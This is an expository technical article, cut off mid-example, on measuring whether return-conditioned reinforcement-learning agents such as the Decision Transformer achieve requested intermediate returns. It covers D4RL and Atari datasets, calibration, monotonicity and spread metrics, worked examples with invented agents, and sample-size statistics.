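# Measuring whether a return-conditioned agent achieves the performance level it was asked for

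## How an agent is asked for a score

Return-conditioned reinforcement learning trains an agent so that its user can ask for a particular score. The user enters a number, and a single trained model should earn about that many points, whether the number is high, middling or low. Researchers test this by running the agent at many requested scores and comparing each request with what the agent earned. Middling requests are the hard part of the test, because an agent can appear to follow requests at both ends of the scale and still have only two or three levels of performance, such as those most common in its training data.

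Papers on the subject often use "alignment" to mean only that the earned score matches the requested score. This usage has nothing to do with human values.

### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step it observes a state (for a simulated robot, the angles and velocities of its joints), chooses an action (how hard to turn each joint) and receives a reward, a number that the task's designer assigns to what just happened. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end of the task, and the return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

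In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded episodes and cannot try out actions while it trains. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) identifies the main difficulty as not knowing what reward would have followed when the learned policy picks an action that the recorded agent did not take. For an agent that is asked for a particular return, the dataset also determines which returns appear in training and how good the coverage of each one is, meaning how much of the data lies at or near that return.

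### Training and use, step by step

The method took its present form between 2019 and 2021. In *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) trained agents to follow commands of the form "obtain so much total reward in so much time". Their agents gathered new episodes as they learned, and the training program kept only the best ones. They acknowledged that, as a result, the finished agent might not reliably obey commands for low returns. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to fixed datasets and used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They described the requested return as a prompt that selects which "skill" the model shows.

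Unlike an ordinary policy, a return-conditioned policy takes a target return as input along with the state. To train it, a program labels every action in the recorded episodes with the return that followed, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. For example, if an episode has five steps with rewards of 2, 0, 3, 1 and 4, the labels are 10, 8, 8, 5 and 4. The model then learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. The Decision Transformer also receives the preceding steps, up to a fixed number (30 in most of the Atari games).

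The training objective measures only how close the model's predicted action is to the recorded one, with no term that favours high returns. A low-return episode is therefore as usable as a high-return one, because its labels record the low return.

When the trained agent runs, there is no recorded future to add up, so the user supplies the number. After each step the program subtracts the reward just received, and what remains is the return-to-go, the part of the target still to be earned. With $R^{\text{target}}$ for the target return and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the rewards, the input at step $t$ is

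$$\hat{R}_t = R^{\text{target}} - \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} r_{t'}$$

Here is an invented five-step episode in which the user asks for 6:

| Step | Return-to-go given to the model | Reward received | Left to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The agent collected 8 points, which is its achieved return. The last entry in the table is always the target minus the achieved return, so zero would have been a perfect match and −2 means the agent overshot by two points. At step 5, the model's inputs included the number 1, the points still outstanding, but it chose an action worth 3. Subtracting each reward keeps the request up to date but does not force the model to use it.

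Negative rewards raise the return-to-go. If the target is 200 and the first step gives a reward of -50, the return-to-go rises to 250, which may be more than any policy could still collect. Srivastava and colleagues met this problem in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, and capped the return-to-go at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

The labels in training and the number in use look identical to the model, but they have a different standing. A training label is true by construction, because the episode really did go on to earn that much. A target is a request, and the data may contain nothing like it. A toy environment that Srivastava and colleagues work through makes the difference concrete. From the starting state, action $a_1$ earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only move, $a_3$, costs 1 point and ends the episode. The alternative first action, $a_2$,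 earns 1 point and ends the episode at once. A table of past experience can then answer every command that has a precedent:

| State | Requested return | Steps allowed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | 1 | $a_1$ |
| start | 1 | 1 | $a_2$ |
| start | 1 | 2 | $a_1$ |
| second state | −1 | 1 | $a_3$ |

In general the table holds frequencies. Among all recorded segments that begin in state $s$, last $h$ steps and earn $d$, the entry for action $a$ is the share that began with $a$:

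$$B(a, s, d, h) = \frac{N^{a}(s, d, h)}{N(s, d, h)}$$

A request for 3 points from the starting state has no row in the table, so both counts are zero and the fraction is undefined. A neural network used instead of the table will still output an action, by generalising from neighbouring cases. Srivastava and colleagues hope that an agent that has hit a ball a few times will infer that a faster ball needs a harder hit. Such inference is plausible where behaviour changes smoothly with the return, but less so where the data contain two very different gaits and the request falls between the returns they earn, because averaging two gaits may not produce a workable gait.

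### Reasons to ask for less than the maximum

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, list several uses for an agent with adjustable performance. Game studios need opponents that suit beginners as well as experts, and makers of educational software have a similar need. People who simulate populations of interacting agents want the agents to differ in ability. In animation and robotics, if the reward is forward speed, a low target should produce walking and a high one running. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, also mention robots that move at varying velocities, and describe the ideal model as a family of policies indexed by the target return. Another use, in principle, would be a medical treatment policy whose intensity a clinician could adjust by degrees. Overshooting the target would matter more there than in a game.

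Developers can also get a mediocre agent in other ways. They can change the reward function and retrain for every level they want, which is slow. They can also save copies of an agent partway through its training, but Tanaka and colleagues object that someone then has to run each copy in the environment to find out how good it is, which is often difficult in practice. A return-conditioned policy should avoid both problems, but only if it earns the return it is asked for. Otherwise, the developer has to run the agent at every target to learn what it will earn, just as they would have to run each saved copy.

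A target return also can't fully specify how an agent should behave, because different behaviours can produce the same return. A robot can earn half the maximum by trotting steadily to the end of the episode or by sprinting and then falling over, but a game designer would not consider these the same opponent. Experiments on intermediate targets mostly measure the return achieved, not the behaviour that produced it.

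### The locomotion datasets

Much of the evidence comes from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) paired each dataset with a simulator, so that researchers can train an agent on the recorded data and then test it in the simulator. The relevant tasks use four simulated robots, which *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) describes: hopper has a single leg, walker2d has two legs, halfcheetah is a cheetah-like runner confined to a vertical plane, and ant is a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal as running as fast as possible without falling.

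For each body there are several datasets, which differ in who did the moving:

- "Medium" data come from a single half-trained agent. Fu and colleagues trained a policy with a standard algorithm, stopped early and recorded a million steps of its behaviour.
- "Medium-replay" data are everything that such an agent did while it was learning, from its first flailing up to the medium level.
- "Medium-expert" data mix equal amounts of medium and expert behaviour.

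Raw returns are not comparable between bodies, so Fu and colleagues defined a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

On the normalised scale, 0 is the average return of an agent that acts at random and 100 is that of a trained expert. All datasets for one body share the same two reference points. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them as −280.18 and 12,135.0 for halfcheetah, −20.27 and 3,234.3 for hopper, and 1.63 and 4,592.3 for walker2d. A halfcheetah episode with a return of 4,770.33 therefore scores 100 × (4,770.33 + 280.18) / (12,135.0 + 280.18), or 40.7. One normalised point is worth about 124 points of raw return in halfcheetah but only 33 in hopper, so errors reported in raw returns can't be compared directly across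 bodies.

The returns in the following table come from *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023); the normalised columns apply the reference points just given.

| Dataset | Episodes | Average return | Best return | Average, normalised | Best, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, medium | 1,000 | 4,770 | 5,309 | 41 | 45 |
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 202 | 3,093 | 4,985 | 27 | 42 |
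| halfcheetah, expert | 1,000 | 10,656 | 11,252 | 88 | 93 |
| hopper, medium | 2,186 | 1,422 | 3,222 | 44 | 100 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 2,041 | 467 | 3,193 | 15 | 99 |
| hopper, expert | 1,027 | 3,511 | 3,759 | 109 | 116 |
| walker2d, medium | 1,190 | 2,852 | 4,227 | 62 | 92 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 1,093 | 683 | 4,132 | 15 | 90 |
| walker2d, expert | 1,000 | 4,921 | 5,012 | 107 | 109 |

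"Medium" is a loose label. Chen and colleagues describe the medium policy as reaching about a third of the expert's score, but the averages here range from 41 to 62, and *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) reports 80 for the medium ant data. Scores can also exceed 100, as those of the hopper and walker2d experts do.

For intermediate targets, the shape of each return distribution matters more than its average. *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2022) notes that the returns in halfcheetah-medium follow a narrow bell curve around one value. A model trained on these data gets nearly the same label at the start of every episode, so it has little chance to learn how to act under a different one. The histograms in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show a wide range of returns for medium-replay,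 many of them low, and two separate peaks for medium-expert. The gap between the peaks is large in halfcheetah, where a target of 8,000 (67 on the normalised scale) lies above the medium agent's best episode and far below the expert's average. Medium-expert data are therefore a natural place to test whether an agent collapses to the modes of its data, meaning that different targets produce only a few distinct levels of performance.

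Hopper's medium data are much more spread out, although they too come from a single policy, probably because an episode ends early when the robot falls. The halfcheetah episodes all run for 1,000 steps, whereas the 2,186 hopper episodes average about 457 (a million steps divided by the number of episodes). Hopper returns therefore depend heavily on how long the robot stays upright, and an agent asked for a middling return may have to fall at a particular time to achieve it.

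D4RL results from different papers need to be compared with care because the dataset files have changed. Fu and colleagues listed 101,000 steps of medium-replay data for halfcheetah, but *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* lists 202,000. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) still trains on medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for the three planar robots.

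### The Atari recordings

The other common source is recordings of Atari 2600 video games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five agents on each of 60 games with DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and stored all 50 million transitions from each agent. The recordings therefore range from near-random play to the agent's final skill, much as medium-replay data do for the robots. At each step, the game had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen, which made the games partly random.

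Chen and colleagues used one per cent of these data, or 500,000 transitions, on four games (Breakout, Qbert, Pong and Seaquest). They set 100 as the score of a professional human player, while Agarwal and colleagues had set it as the score of the fully trained DQN agent, so the two papers' normalised Atari scores are on different scales. Scores also vary widely between games on the same scale. Chen and colleagues' model averaged 267.5 in Breakout and 2.5 in Seaquest, so an error of two points would be less than 1% of the average score in Breakout but most of it in Seaquest.

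Most published results on both test beds come from agents given very high targets, a practice that Yang and Zhang call standard. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, for example, sets the target at 12,000 for every halfcheetah dataset, including the medium one, whose best episode scored 5,309. An agent that had learned to run could do well under this protocol even if it ignored its target.

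## What a response curve shows and how it is scored

A response curve plots the achieved return against the target return. To draw one, a tester picks a set of targets, called the target grid, runs the agent for several episodes at each target, and averages the returns for each target. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plots the requested return on the horizontal axis and the achieved return on the vertical axis, with a dashed diagonal for a perfect match.

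A reader can recognise some failures by eye. A horizontal curve means that the agent earns the same amount whatever the user asks for. A curve parallel to the diagonal means that the agent follows the request but is off by a constant amount. A staircase means that the agent has only a few levels of performance and switches between them as the target rises. But a curve of averages doesn't show single episodes, and dozens of curves are hard to compare by eye, so researchers also compute a few numbers for each curve. These numbers measure different things, so an agent can do very well on one and badly on another.

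### Five properties and their formulas

Suppose the grid has $K$ targets, $g_1 < g_2 < \dots < g_K$, and the tester runs $n$ episodes at each. Let $x_{ij}$ be the return achieved in episode $j$ at target $g_i$, and let $m_i$ be the average of the $n$ returns at that target.

Responsiveness is how much the achieved return changes when the target changes. The simplest summary is the slope of the straight line that best fits the curve, where $\bar g$ and $\bar m$ are averages over the grid:

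$$b = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}$$

A slope of 1 means that the average return rises by one point for each extra point requested, and a slope of 0 means that it does not change. A tester can also compute the slope between each pair of neighbouring targets, $(m_{i+1}-m_i)/(g_{i+1}-g_i)$, to find flat stretches and sudden jumps.

An agent has monotonicity if a higher target never yields a lower expected return:

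$$\mu_1 \le \mu_2 \le \dots \le \mu_K$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected return at target $g_i$, which $m_i$ approaches as the number of episodes grows. One can measure violations by counting the pairs of targets in which the higher target produced the lower average return. Some of these reversals will be noise. An agent with a perfectly flat curve and noisy returns will show reversals in about half of all pairs, so a reversal counts against an agent only if it is larger than chance would produce.

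Yang and Zhang instead use monotonicity as a constraint during training, requiring that the estimated value of the action the model picks not fall when the target rises. This constraint applies to a learned estimate at each step, so the tester still has to run the agent to find out whether the returns of whole episodes rise with the target.

Calibration error is the distance between the target and the mean achieved return, averaged over targets:

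$$E_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lvert m_i - g_i \rvert$$

Spread is the variation between episodes run with the same target. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which has one value per target:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_{ij}-m_i)^2}$$

Finally, the hit rate is the share of single episodes whose return lies within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target:

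$$h_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,j : \lvert x_{ij}-g_i\rvert \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

The tolerance is the tester's choice, and a hit rate without it has no meaning.

### Five invented agents

The differences between these measures are easiest to see on made-up agents. Each example uses seven equally spaced targets: 0, 16.7, 33.3, 50, 66.7, 83.3 and 100.

- The Constant agent always scores 50.
- The Sluggish agent scores 40 plus a fifth of the target, so its scores run only from 40 to 60.
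- The Overshooting agent scores 20 more than the target, but never more than 100.
- The Gambling agent scores either 100 or 0. The probability of 100 is the target divided by 100, so at a target of 33.3 it scores 100 in one episode out of three.
- The Three-level agent can score only 16.7, 50 or 83.3. It gives the lowest of these for the three lowest targets, 50 for the target of 50, and the highest for the rest.

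For the Constant agent, the misses at the seven targets are 50, 33.3, 16.7, 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 50, and their average is 28.6. The table gives this average for all five agents, along with the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. The hit rate uses a tolerance of 10 points and averages over the seven targets.

| Agent | Slope | Pearson correlation | Mean absolute error, averaging episodes first | Root mean squared error, averaging episodes first | Mean absolute error, episode by episode | Root mean squared error, episode by episode | Hit rate (±10) |
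|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | undefined | 28.6 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 14% |
| Sluggish | 0.20 | 1.00 | 22.9 | 26.7 | 22.9 | 26.7 | 14% |
| Overshooting | 0.86 | 0.99 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 14% |
| Gambling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 27.8 | 37.3 | 29% |
| Three-level | 0.86 | 0.93 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 43% |

The Constant agent's error of 28.6 is the lowest that an agent ignoring its target can expect on this grid, because the constant that minimises the mean absolute distance to a set of targets is their median, which is 50 here. An agent stuck at 0 or at 100 has an error of 50. An error clearly below 28.6 is evidence that the agent responds to its target at least a little. An error above 28.6 does not show that the agent ignores its target, because the agent may respond strongly but in the wrong way. For example, an agent that scored 100 minus the target would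 have an error of 57.1.

None of the five properties guarantees another. The Constant agent has no spread and is monotone, because its return never falls as the target rises, but its responsiveness is zero. An agent that scored 100 minus the target would be fully responsive but would break monotonicity at every step. The Overshooting agent is responsive and monotone and has no spread, but it misses five of the seven targets by 20 points. The Gambling agent has perfect calibration but a very large spread. A small calibration error does not guarantee monotonicity either. An agent that scored 50 when asked for 33.3 and 33.3 when asked for 50, and was exact elsewhere, would have an error of only 4.8.

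The hit rate is also independent of the average and standard deviation. A robot with a target of 100 might earn exactly 100 in nine episodes out of ten, and fall over at once in the other, earning nothing. Its hit rate would be at least 90%, but its average return would be 90 and its standard deviation 30.

One of these properties guarantees another only when the agent is extremely accurate. If the expected return equals the target everywhere on the grid, the slope must be 1 and the order must be right. If every episode's return is within 10 points of the target, the average return is too. Real agents are rarely that accurate, so a tester has to measure each property separately.

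The Three-level agent is the most relevant to whether an agent meets intermediate targets or collapses to modes. Among the four agents without randomness, it has the lowest error and the highest hit rate, and its correlation of 0.93 looks good, but a user who asks for seven levels of play gets only three. Its overall slope of 0.86 is the same as the Overshooting agent's, but the slopes between neighbouring targets differ. They are 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the Three-level agent, and 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0 for the Overshooting agent.

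The Gambling agent has also collapsed, but to two levels instead of three. Only its proportion of good and bad episodes changes with the target, so its response curve is a perfect diagonal and the slopes between neighbouring targets are all 1. A tester can detect both kinds of collapse by plotting a histogram of the returns from all targets together. If the targets are evenly spaced, the returns of an agent that follows them closely fill the range evenly, while the Gambling agent's returns form one spike at 0 and another at 100.

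### Averaging first, or taking the error episode by episode

The Gambling agent's error is either 0 or 27.8, depending only on the order of two operations. The first figure comes from averaging the episodes at each target and then measuring the distance to the target. The second comes from measuring the distance in every episode and averaging the distances:

$$E_{\text{episode}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert x_{ij}-g_i\rvert$$

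At a target of 33.3, a third of the Gambling agent's episodes score 100 and miss the target by 66.7, while two thirds score 0 and miss it by 33.3. The average miss is 44.4. If the tester averages the scores before comparing them with the target, the average is 33.3 and the measured miss is zero.

The episode-by-episode error is never smaller than the error of the averages. The two are equal at a target when all episodes fall on the same side of it, which is normal at the ends of the scale. For example, an agent that can't score more than 100 can only miss a target of 100 from below. An agent can miss an intermediate target on both sides, so whether the error is computed before or after averaging matters most for those targets.

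Squared errors split neatly into two parts. Let $X$ be the return of one episode at target $g$, with expected value $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Write the miss as $X - g = (X-\mu) + (\mu - g)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $X-\mu$ does, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-g)^2\big] = (\mu-g)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The first part is the squared bias, where bias is the agent's average return minus the requested return, and the second is the variance, or squared spread. When the user asks the Constant agent for 100, its bias is −50 and its variance is zero, so the expected squared error is 2,500. When the user asks the Gambling agent for 50, its bias is zero and its variance is 2,500, so the expected squared error is also 2,500. To reduce this error, the Constant agent has to learn another level of performance, while the Gambling agent already has the right average and has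 to become consistent.

Squaring also gives large misses more weight. Over individual episodes, the Gambling agent has a lower mean absolute error than the Constant agent (27.8 against 28.6) but a higher root mean squared error (37.3 against 33.3), because many of its misses are very large. Two papers could therefore correctly rank the same agents in different orders if they used different measures.

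Another weakness of the error of the averages is that it depends on the number of episodes. With $n$ episodes, the expected squared distance between the measured average and the target is $(\mu-g)^2 + \sigma^2/n$, so noise inflates it. The Gambling agent's true calibration error is zero, but a tester would measure about 8 with ten episodes per target and about 2.5 with a hundred. Subtracting $s_i^2/n$ from each squared distance corrects for this. The episode-by-episode error doesn't need this correction because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of episodes.

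Papers do not always make clear which version they report. Tanaka and colleagues define their error per episode but do not say whether they average the episodes before computing their published figures, while Yang and Zhang compute a root mean squared error from one achieved score per target. The choice hardly matters if an agent's returns vary little between episodes for a given target, but an agent that switches at random between the performance levels in its data can look perfect under one version and no better than ignoring the target under the other.

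The right way to score an agent depends on how it will be used. Someone simulating thousands of agents may need only their average performance to be correct, but someone playing one match against an opponent of a requested strength needs the agent to perform close to that strength in that match.

Pei and colleagues propose an error for single decisions. In a situation $h$ with target $g$, the "value-level" error of an action $a$ is

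$$\lvert g - Q^*(h,a)\rvert$$

where $Q^*(h,a)$ is the return to expect after taking the action and then continuing as well as possible, using only actions whose values one can estimate reliably. This separates a poor choice of action from bad luck later in the episode. However, an expected value is the same for a safe 50 and for an even bet between 0 and 100, so an agent could have a value-level error of zero at the moment it places the Gambling agent's bet. The definition also assumes the best possible continuation, whereas the agent will go on steering towards its target. Pei and colleagues expect small errors at each step to bring the episode's return closer to the target as a trend, and they offer no guarantee.

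### What a correlation leaves out

Some researchers summarise the curve with a correlation. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

The correlation is exactly 1 for any rising straight line, whatever its position or slope. The Sluggish agent therefore has a perfect correlation despite an error of 22.9, which is not far from the Constant agent's.

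Rank correlations discard even more and keep only the order. Kendall's version compares all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of targets. With $C$ pairs in which the higher target brought the higher average, and $D$ pairs in which it brought the lower one,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Of the Three-level agent's 21 pairs, 15 are in the right order and 6 are ties, so $\tau$ is 0.71 (a common correction for ties raises it to 0.85). Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation between the ranks of the targets and the ranks of the averages. The Sluggish agent scores 1 on both measures.

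The closest thing to a formal treatment comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field in which a user sets weights on several objectives instead of naming one target return. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines the controllability of an objective as the average, over all weights a user might choose, of a function that rates how well the resulting returns match the weights. For that function, it proposes Kendall's rank correlation if one assumes only that returns should rise with the weight, and Spearman's if one also expects some proportionality. Spearman's accounts for the size of rank differences but, as the Sluggish agent shows, it cannot detect when returns move much less than they should.

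Their experiment supports measuring the response directly. In three games, they compared an agent that received the user's weights with two that did not, and scored all three agents with the field's standard metrics. One of these metrics is hypervolume, which rises as an agent's results come to dominate more of the range of possible outcomes. In two of the three games, an agent that never received the weights had the best hypervolume. The rank correlations between an objective's weight and how much of it the agent earned were more informative. In Snake, they ranged from 0.96 for one objective to −0.66 for another, so the agent tended to earn less of the second objective as the user gave it more weight.

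For agents that ignore their input, de las Heras Molins and colleagues call the correlation uninformative and look at the low variance of the returns instead. The correlation is also uninformative for the Constant agent, because its averages do not vary and the Pearson formula divides zero by zero. In a real test, random noise would make the averages vary slightly, and the formula would return a meaningless number. With seven targets and ordinary noise, about one flat agent in eight would show a correlation above 0.5 by chance, so a correlation is safe to interpret only alongside the slope.

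### How the target grid changes a score

An agent's score depends on the grid of targets. The Three-level agent has no error with targets of 16.7, 50 and 83.3, but an error of 16.7 with targets of 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. If the tester tries only 0 and 100, the Gambling agent gets a perfect score on every measure, including the hit rate. A grid therefore needs more targets than the agent is likely to have performance levels, and some of them should fall in the gaps between the common returns in the training data.

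The reference value, which is the error of an agent that ignores its target, also depends on how many targets are tested. If an agent always scores 50 and the targets are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, its mean absolute error is 33.3 with three targets, 28.6 with seven and 27.3 with eleven, and approaches 25 as more targets are added. Its root mean squared error on the same three grids is 40.8, 33.3 and 31.6, and approaches 28.9. A mean absolute error of 27 would therefore be slightly better than ignoring the target on a seven-target grid and slightly worse on a very fine one.

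The spacing of the targets also affects the score. An even grid gives equal weight to every part of the range, including returns that hardly any recorded episode achieved. A tester could instead place the targets at percentiles of the training data, so that common returns appear more often. But if the dataset had one group of episodes near 40 and another near 90, nearly all the percentile targets would be close to 40 or 90, and an agent that could reach only those two levels would get an excellent score. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this by spacing their targets evenly between a low and a high return from the dataset.

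Targets outside the agent's reach add an error that no training can remove. Suppose an agent hits every target up to 100 exactly but cannot score higher. On seven evenly spaced targets from 0 to 150, its average error is 10.7. Some targets within the agent's range may also be unreachable. Pei and colleagues point out that when actions are discrete, there may be values between the lowest and the highest that no action can attain. For instance, no episode can earn 12 points in a game that awards points in fives.

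### How normalisation changes a score

Rescaling returns multiplies the errors and the spread by a constant. It does not change the correlations or the slope if the tester rescales both axes in the same way, or the hit rate if the tester also rescales the tolerance. So within one dataset, normalisation cannot change which agent has the smaller error, but it can make the error look large or small.

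The D4RL normalised score scales returns using reference points that are fixed for each robot, whereas Tanaka and colleagues set 0 and 100 at the lowest and highest target for each dataset. They do this because agents trained on different datasets can reach very different levels of performance, which makes errors on a fixed scale hard to compare between datasets.

Suppose an agent trained on the medium data for halfcheetah ignores its target and always earns 4,770, the average return in those data. If a tester asks it for seven targets from 4,470 to 5,070, its mean absolute error is 171 points of raw return. On a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, this error is 28.6, the reference value for ignoring the target. On the D4RL scale, where one point equals about 124 points of return, it is 1.4, which would look excellent. If the tester instead spreads the seven targets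 over the whole D4RL scale from 0 to 100, the same agent's error on that scale rises to 29.9.

Averages over several datasets need more care, because each dataset's weight in the average depends on the scale. On the D4RL scale, a dataset with a narrow range of targets adds very little to the average error, even if the agent ignores the target. On a scale fitted to each dataset's own targets, it contributes as much as any other dataset, and a miss of a few raw points may count as a serious failure. A reader can guard against both effects by comparing the reported error with that of the best constant agent, computed on the same grid and scale.

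### How many episodes it takes to tell two targets apart

An agent may respond so weakly, or vary so much, that a tester cannot tell whether a request for 50 produces anything different from a request for 33.3. The standard calculation for comparing two averages gives the number of episodes needed at each target. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the two expected returns and $\sigma$ the spread at each target. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none,

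$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to training seeds (complete training runs that differ only in their random numbers) and stresses that halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds required. The same holds for episodes.

On the seven-point grid, an agent on the diagonal has neighbouring averages 16.7 points apart. Separating them takes about 6 episodes per target if the returns have a spread of 10 points, and 23 if the spread is 20. For the Gambling agent, separating 33.3 from 50 takes about 134 episodes per target. The Sluggish agent's neighbouring averages are only 3.3 points apart, so separating them would take 142 episodes per target if its returns had a spread of 10 points. Tanaka and colleagues ran 100 episodes per target for each trained robot agent and 10 for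 each Atari agent. Ten episodes can separate neighbours on the diagonal only if the spread is below about 13 points.

If the targets are 5 points apart instead of 16.7, a tester needs about eleven times as many episodes at each target to tell it from its neighbour. The overall slope takes far fewer episodes to measure, because every episode on the grid contributes to it. With a spread of 20 points and ten episodes at each of the seven targets, the slope has a margin of error of about ±0.14, but the tester could not reliably separate any two neighbouring targets. A modest experiment can therefore establish that an agent responds to its target in general without establishing whether it distinguishes 50 from 66.7. The second claim is harder to establish, and it is the one that matters for intermediate targets.

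These numbers are based on the assumption that averages roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that a test's stated error rates can be wrong when its assumptions are not met. Non-normal performance distributions are common. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that only about 32% of the performance distributions it tested showed no significant departure from normality. The rest included skewed and two-peaked distributions. The formula is therefore better for planning an experiment than for judging its result.

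### Error bars across training seeds are not spread

The ± that most papers put after each result usually doesn't measure the variation a user would experience. The ± values that Tanaka and colleagues report, for example, are standard errors across three training seeds, which indicate how much the average would change if someone trained the agent again.

Suppose a developer trains the Gambling agent three times and runs each copy for 100 episodes at a target of 50. Every episode scores 0 or 100, but each copy's average will typically be within about 5 points of 50, and the standard error of the mean across the three copies will be about 2.9. The developer would report 50 ± 2.9, even though every episode missed the target by 50 points. Running more episodes per copy would shrink the standard error further without making any episode more accurate.

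In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) distinguish variation between training runs from variation between repeated episodes of one fixed, trained policy. They note that a confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an estimate, so it is unsuitable for measuring how widely the results vary. To measure that spread, they recommend the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because extreme values affect it less than they affect the standard deviation. They add a measure of risk, the average return over the worst few per cent of episodes.

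Neither the interquartile range nor the measure of risk is quite enough for an agent with a target. At a target of 16.7, the Gambling agent scores 0 in five episodes out of six, so its 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0 and its interquartile range is 0, although its standard deviation is 37. The measure of risk covers only the lower tail, which makes sense when a higher score is always better, but an agent that should play at a beginner's level fails just as badly when it scores 100 as when it scores too low.

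The mean and standard deviation together can also mislead. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the average return across trained agents is about −425, but the most likely result is −450 and some agents get −250. The safest remedy is to publish the distribution. *Let's Play Again* (2019) found that the scores of trained Atari agents vary considerably from one game to the next, and it recommends publishing the distribution for several training seeds.

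*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) plots, for every score $\tau$, the share of runs that scored more than $\tau$. A tester can draw the same plot for the episodes at one target. For an agent that reliably earns 50, the line stays at 100% up to a score of 50 and then drops to zero. For the Gambling agent at the same target, the line stays at 50% from 0 to 100. The area under each line is 50, because the area equals the mean when returns are never negative.

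### What a complete report would contain

A reader who wants to know whether an agent meets intermediate targets would need the following:

- the target grid, how the tester chose it, and the coverage of the training data at each target;
- the number of training seeds and the number of episodes per seed and target, as two separate figures;
- the mean achieved return at every target, with its uncertainty, in raw returns as well as on the normalised scale;
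- the overall slope, the slopes between neighbouring targets, and any reversals too large to be noise;
- the error of the averages and the error taken episode by episode, with the formula for each, beside the error of the best constant agent on the same grid and scale;
- the spread between episodes at every target for each trained agent, preferably as a full distribution;
- the hit rate at every target, with its tolerance. An average over the grid is not enough, because the Gambling agent's 29% comes entirely from the targets of 0 and 100, and its hit rate at the five targets in between is zero.

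## Theory: when a return-conditioned agent can meet its target

An agent can miss its target because it learned badly, or because its data and environment make the target impossible to hit. To study the second cause alone, theorists imagine an ideal agent that has unlimited recorded episodes and reproduces every pattern in them. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how far such an agent's expected return can fall below its target.

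In state $s$, with $g$ points still to earn, the ideal agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the recorded agent chose $a$ in state $s$, $P(g \mid s)$ is the probability that it went on to earn exactly $g$ from $s$, and $P(g \mid s, a)$ is the same probability given that it chose $a$. This is essentially the frequency table of Srivastava and colleagues with unlimited data.

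### A game in which the ideal agent never misses

In an invented game with four steps, the player at each step either presses a button and earns 1 point, or waits and earns nothing. The recorded player chose by tossing a fair coin each time, and the user asks for 2 points.

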